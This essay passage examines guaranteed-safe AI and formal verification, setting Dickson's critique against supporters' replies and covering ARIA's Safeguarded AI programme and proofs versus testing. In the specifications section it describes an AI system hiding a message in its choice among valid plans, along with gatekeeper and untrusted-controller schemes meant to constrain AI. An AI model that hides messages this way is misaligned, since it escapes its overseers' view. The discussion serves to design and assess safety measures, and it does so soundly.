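The guaranteed-safe AI proposal makes a more qualified claim, because it defines its guarantee relative to a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues still argue that the approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. Someone could agree that the alternatives are weak and still doubt that this approach can supply the premises its guarantee depends on.

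*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson, raises that doubt in detail, and supporters of guaranteed-safe AI have published replies. The dispute concerns four premises:

| Premise | Dickson's objection | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model covers what the real world can do | scientists can barely simulate one simple cell for 20 minutes, let alone a human body for years | the model only has to set limits that reality stays within |
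| We know enough about the starting state | mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data | a model can allow for a range of starting states |
| The specification captures safety | nobody can define "harm" or "misinformation" precisely | specify narrower conditions, such as states the system must avoid |
| AI will help build the models in time | AI that is good enough will arrive too late | AI is already improving quickly at formal proofs |

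### Models that cover more than reality

The reply about limits is the most important one. Supporters want a *sound over-approximation*, a model that may include behaviour the real world never shows but leaves out nothing that the real world can do. Safety then follows from two inclusions:

real behaviours ⊆ modelled behaviours ⊆ acceptable behaviours

A verifier can prove the right-hand inclusion, that everything the model allows is safe. The left-hand inclusion, that the model covers everything that can really happen, is a claim about the world, so it needs evidence from outside the proof. A broader model is more likely to cover the world, but it makes safety harder to prove. If the cart's model lets people appear anywhere at any speed, it certainly covers every real warehouse, but then a verifier can prove the cart safe only if it stays parked. Critics doubt that a model of anything as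 complicated as a society or a human body can cover what really happens and still be narrow enough to be useful.

Omohundro answers that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. Its equation of motion is m·d²x/dt² = −kx, where x is the weight's distance from rest, m its mass and k the spring's stiffness. The equation implies that the energy E never changes, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from rest, whatever path it takes. This is a good answer to the demand for perfect simulation, but it depends on having the right equation, which we have for a spring and not for a virus in a human body.

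Supporters have suggested a method that doesn't need such an equation. To show that a virus cannot infect people, they would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it enter a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for a cautious test. But it assumes that the only danger is a virus entering cells. Dickson points out that a DNA sequence can also do harm if somebody inserts it directly into a cell with gene-editing tools.

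The other strategy is to build something simpler. In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro argues that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. For DNA synthesis, this could mean a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list. A proof about such a machine is realistic because it doesn't involve biology, but whoever compiles the list still has to get the biology right. This is an improvement, since a biosafety board can review a list and nobody can review a human body. However, proving that the machine makes only approved sequences doesn't prove that it makes nothing harmful.

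### Specifications and scope

In a similar exchange over specifications, supporters say that engineers can often replace "safe" with something easier to check. For example, a capable but untrusted controller is allowed to run a power grid only while a simple backup controller could still return the grid to a safe state. The verifier then has to check only a few steps ahead.

An AI system can satisfy a specification and still hide a message in its choice of plan. If 1,024 different plans satisfy the specification, the choice can encode 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Supporters propose requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one, so that the system can only give that plan or refuse. Few practical problems have only one acceptable solution, so supporters would also accept a limit on how much information the choice can convey.

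The evidence is discouraging for AI agents that work with ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that when models translate instructions into formal specifications, the syntax is usually right but the meaning is often wrong, so verification based on them "risks false assurance". It also reports an experiment in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to tasks being completed safely. Requiring each action to be safe was the wrong specification for that goal. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run Proofcraft and helped to verify seL4, give a similar warning, reported by Inc. Russia. They fear that developers who let AI write specifications may feel safer than they are.

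Supporters concede that their method does not suit chatbots and works best in areas that science understands well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Critics find this frustrating because supporters cite powerful general-purpose AI to show that the work is urgent, but cite grids to show that it is feasible. Both arguments may be sound, but a reader who combines them could conclude that mathematics can make general-purpose AI safe, which neither argument supports. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but does not think it can replace work on AI safety, because explicit software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best.

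Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers formally checked that its software would not fail because of certain internal flaws. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Even if proofs had removed all of the software risk, the chance of failure would have fallen only from 50% to about 40%.

Dickson's objection to the fourth premise is now partly out of date. AI systems write proofs on a scale that seemed remote in 2024, as Claude's no-crash proofs show. But they have not shown that they can produce trustworthy models of bodies or societies, which was the harder half of his objection.

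### What ARIA now aims for

The main public funder of this research has changed its aims. In the first thesis of Safeguarded AI, published in early 2024, one aim was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. Another was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper", which checks each output before it can affect the world.

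In the May 2026 version, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized models to building verification tools. International agreement on gatekeepers also became less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The new thesis is still ambitious. It describes AI-written code, chip designs and control systems that would carry "quantitative guarantees of correctness and fail-safety", but it usually states the conditions. A planning tool would offer guarantees "relative to a formal model", and a theorem in the proposed database would be true provided that the proof checker and its axioms are sound. One part of the programme develops ways for people to find hidden assumptions. Ammann also lists as an open question whether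 frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030, which the programme itself assumes. The programme may still fail, but its success no longer depends on governments requiring gatekeepers.

### Rejecting a proof because it has assumptions

Some people make the opposite mistake and dismiss a proof because it is conditional. Testing has conditions too, as the self-driving car's million miles showed. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show a failure rate below one in a million, we would need about three million such tests, all typical of real use. A proof covers every input in its stated range, including unusual ones.

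Many assumptions matter equally to testing and proof. Rowhammer can corrupt a program that passed every test as easily as one with a correctness proof, so it is no reason to prefer testing. A fair comparison depends on which assumptions each method adds and how well we can check them.

Formal verification and testing catch different mistakes. Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson, the head of the testing company Antithesis, said his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests then found further flaws in the code.

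Enthusiasts for proof can overlook this. In *Why Testing AI for Safety Is Necessary — But Still Not Enough*, Somani (2026) tells business leaders that formal methods "define what failures are impossible", though the article later limits this to specific properties within a defined boundary. Somani's example of what testing misses is Robodebt, an Australian government system that sent people false debt notices because it averaged their income over time. A proof would probably not have helped, because the specification was wrong. The government had chosen the averaging rule, so a verifier would have confirmed that the software followed it, and somebody would still have had to question the rule.

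### Keeping the conditions attached

Experts still publish claims without their conditions. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, says that verification guarantees that AI systems "behave exactly as intended". A summary of RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* says that formally verified protocols "ensure" the confidentiality of AI models' weights. It mentions limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access separately, as reasons why the design would not suit everyone, but the protection probably depends on them as well. Both claims can keep their conditions without becoming much longer:

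| Claim | With its conditions |
|---|---|
| Verification guarantees that AI systems behave exactly as intended | Verification can prove that software has the security properties we wrote down, if the hardware and the people around it behave as the proof assumes |
| Verified protocols ensure that model weights stay confidential | Verified protocols keep model weights confidential from the attackers we modelled, as long as the software stays fixed, connections stay limited and nobody unauthorized gets into the building |

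Readers can also use the longer versions to work out what to do. Someone who runs the data centre, for example, can see that a software update or an unlocked door could void the guarantee, which they couldn't tell from the word "ensure".
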